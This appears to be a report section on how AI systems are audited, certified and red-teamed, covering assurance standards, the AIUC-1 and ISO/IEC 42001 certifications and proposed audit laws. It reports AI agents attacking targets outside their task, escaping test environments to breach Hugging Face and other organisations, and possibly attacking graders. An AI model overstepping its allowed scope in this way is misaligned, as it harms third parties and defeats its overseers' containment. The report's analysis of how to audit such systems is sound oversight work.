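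AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, helps clients meet it and runs the attacks, so it is partly testing its own advice. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise the companies it audits. That protects the final decision only as far as Schellman can check AIUC's attacks and grading as well as the client's documents.

AIUC answers that an insurer loses money if it certifies unsafe agents. In Fortune (2025), its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the model to car crash tests, pointing out that independent bodies run them, not Toyota. Insurers do have a reason to find faults that lead to claims, but the incentive is weaker for harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds its limit. If a policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a leak costs the customer $1 million or $20 million. The podcast listing links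 the insurance to Lloyd's of London, and if other underwriters there pay most of the claims, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test.

The comparison with crash tests has another weakness, because attackers study their target and change their approach after a failed attempt, while a crash-test barrier stays the same. Over several years, an insurer can learn from claims which certified agents attackers have broken, but AIUC-1 is too new to have produced much of that evidence.

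### Findings, certificates and opinions

Buyers receive test results in several kinds of document, which support different conclusions. A penetration tester lists findings without giving an overall verdict on the system. A certificate states that a product or organisation met a standard's requirements. In an assurance report, the assurer examines a claim usually made by the company's own management.

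Accountants write many assurance reports under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The standard defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assurer collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states that, in its opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assurer does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. It typically reports only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

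Suppose a bank claims it ran every customer message through its filter from January to June. For limited assurance, an assurer might interview the engineers, read the settings and look at a few logs. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would also check who could have switched the filter off, whether the logs are complete, and whether a sample of messages from the whole period went through the filter. If 60 randomly chosen messages all went through it, the assurer could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of messages had skipped it.

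ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks precise enough for different assurers to reach similar conclusions. A claim such as "Version 4 of our filter blocked at least 95% of the attacks in this test set on 1 June" can meet that requirement, but "Our chatbot is safe" is too vague. Changi Airport could not have obtained an opinion that AskMax was "sufficiently robust" without first defining that term itself, because the industry had no definition.

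The level of assurance describes how sure the assurer is of the claim, not how safe the system is. An assurer could give reasonable assurance that a filter blocked 60% of a set of attacks, and the filter would still be poor.

| Document | What the issuer states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| List of findings | These attacks worked under these conditions | Faults that the testers missed |
| Product certificate, such as AIUC-1 | The agent met the standard when tested | Attacks outside the standard, later changes |
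| Management certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has the required processes | Whether a given system resists attack |
| Limited assurance report | Nothing suggested that the claim was wrong | Errors that more work might have found |
| Reasonable assurance report | The claim is correct in all material respects | Anything the claim doesn't cover |
| Tester accreditation | The firm is competent at certain tests | The quality of any particular test |

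Vendors often cite ISO/IEC 42001 in their marketing. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* explains that the standard sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and improves its management of AI. As with ETSI's standard, a company could meet these requirements even if its chatbot is easy to jailbreak.

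### A control that exists and a control that works

An auditor can confirm from the settings that a filter is installed and from the logs that it runs. This is relatively easy because the records already exist, both parties can agree on what they show, and nobody is trying to defeat the check. It is much harder to establish whether the filter stops attacks, because the auditor needs a policy that defines a harmful reply, a set of attacks, a reliable grader, and skilled people who adapt their attacks to the defence.

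Auditing terms can obscure this difference. A Type 1 report on a company's computer controls covers their design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year. "Operated effectively" usually means that a control worked as described, not that attackers failed. If a filter is described only as inspecting every message, it could pass without stopping any.

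An opinion on whether a filter is running is still useful, though it is easier to give than one on whether the filter works. Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for almost a year, and an auditor could have found this by checking the configuration, without writing any jailbreaks. Buyers need evidence that a filter is both running and effective, because it gives little protection otherwise.

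### Why the configuration belongs in the scope

Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) advises evaluators to access a system the way its users would and to reproduce its tools, guardrails and filters, since omitting any of these means testing a different system.

Some tests deliberately run a model without its safeguards. In September 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported on tests of the model with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

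The result shows how the model may behave if its classifiers fail or an attacker gets past them. It doesn't give the attack success rate for the product that customers use. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten of these attacks, the rate would fall to about 3%, but a test without them can't show whether they would. A report should therefore state, next to the result, whether each safeguard was on or off, because headlines tend to leave such conditions out.

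### When a test escapes

Switching off a safeguard for a test also leaves fewer barriers between the model and outside systems. In 2026, several developers found the remaining barriers inadequate. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems, as The Straits Times reports.

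In Anthropic's case, the cause was misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three models were involved and that a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

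The Meta and Google cases involved Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Hiring a specialist therefore doesn't remove the risk, and the contract has to specify who is responsible for containment.

In an ordinary penetration test, people choose their targets from those the contract allows. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps and may not respect a limit set only in the contract. The client also can't authorise an attack on a third party. The scope of an agent test should state which outside addresses the agent can reach, who confirmed before the test started that it could reach no others, who watches the logs during the test, who can stop it, and who informs any third party the agent harms.

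Containment also affects whether the result is valid. An agent that reaches the real internet may look up an answer or attack the grading system, and its score then no longer measures how well it does the task. But a model may behave differently in a simulation that is too obviously artificial than it would in real use. Testers have to accept some loss of realism, and they should describe it in the report.

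### Who is asking for audits

Most of the engagements above were voluntary, but governments are starting to ask for outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, add to the demand for auditors or independent certifiers.

AB 1405 is mainly about auditors. Its 2025 text would require them to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment makes auditors easier to identify and hold to account, but it doesn't establish how they should test a system.

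The first version of SB 813, in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. Each organisation would propose its own plan for judging risk, so this version set no common test method. Certifiers could adopt better tests without waiting for a new law. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and the attorney general's office would need enough expertise to recognise a weak plan.

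What the public learns from an audit under any such law, including Illinois's, depends on what the auditor is required to examine. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its written safety plan checks whether controls exist and staff follow them. Attacking the model as well requires different skills, access to unreleased systems and a secure place to run the tests.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Accounting firms could give an opinion on the internal controls using methods they already have. That opinion could be correct even if the company's models are easy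 to jailbreak, unless the company also asks its auditor to test the models.
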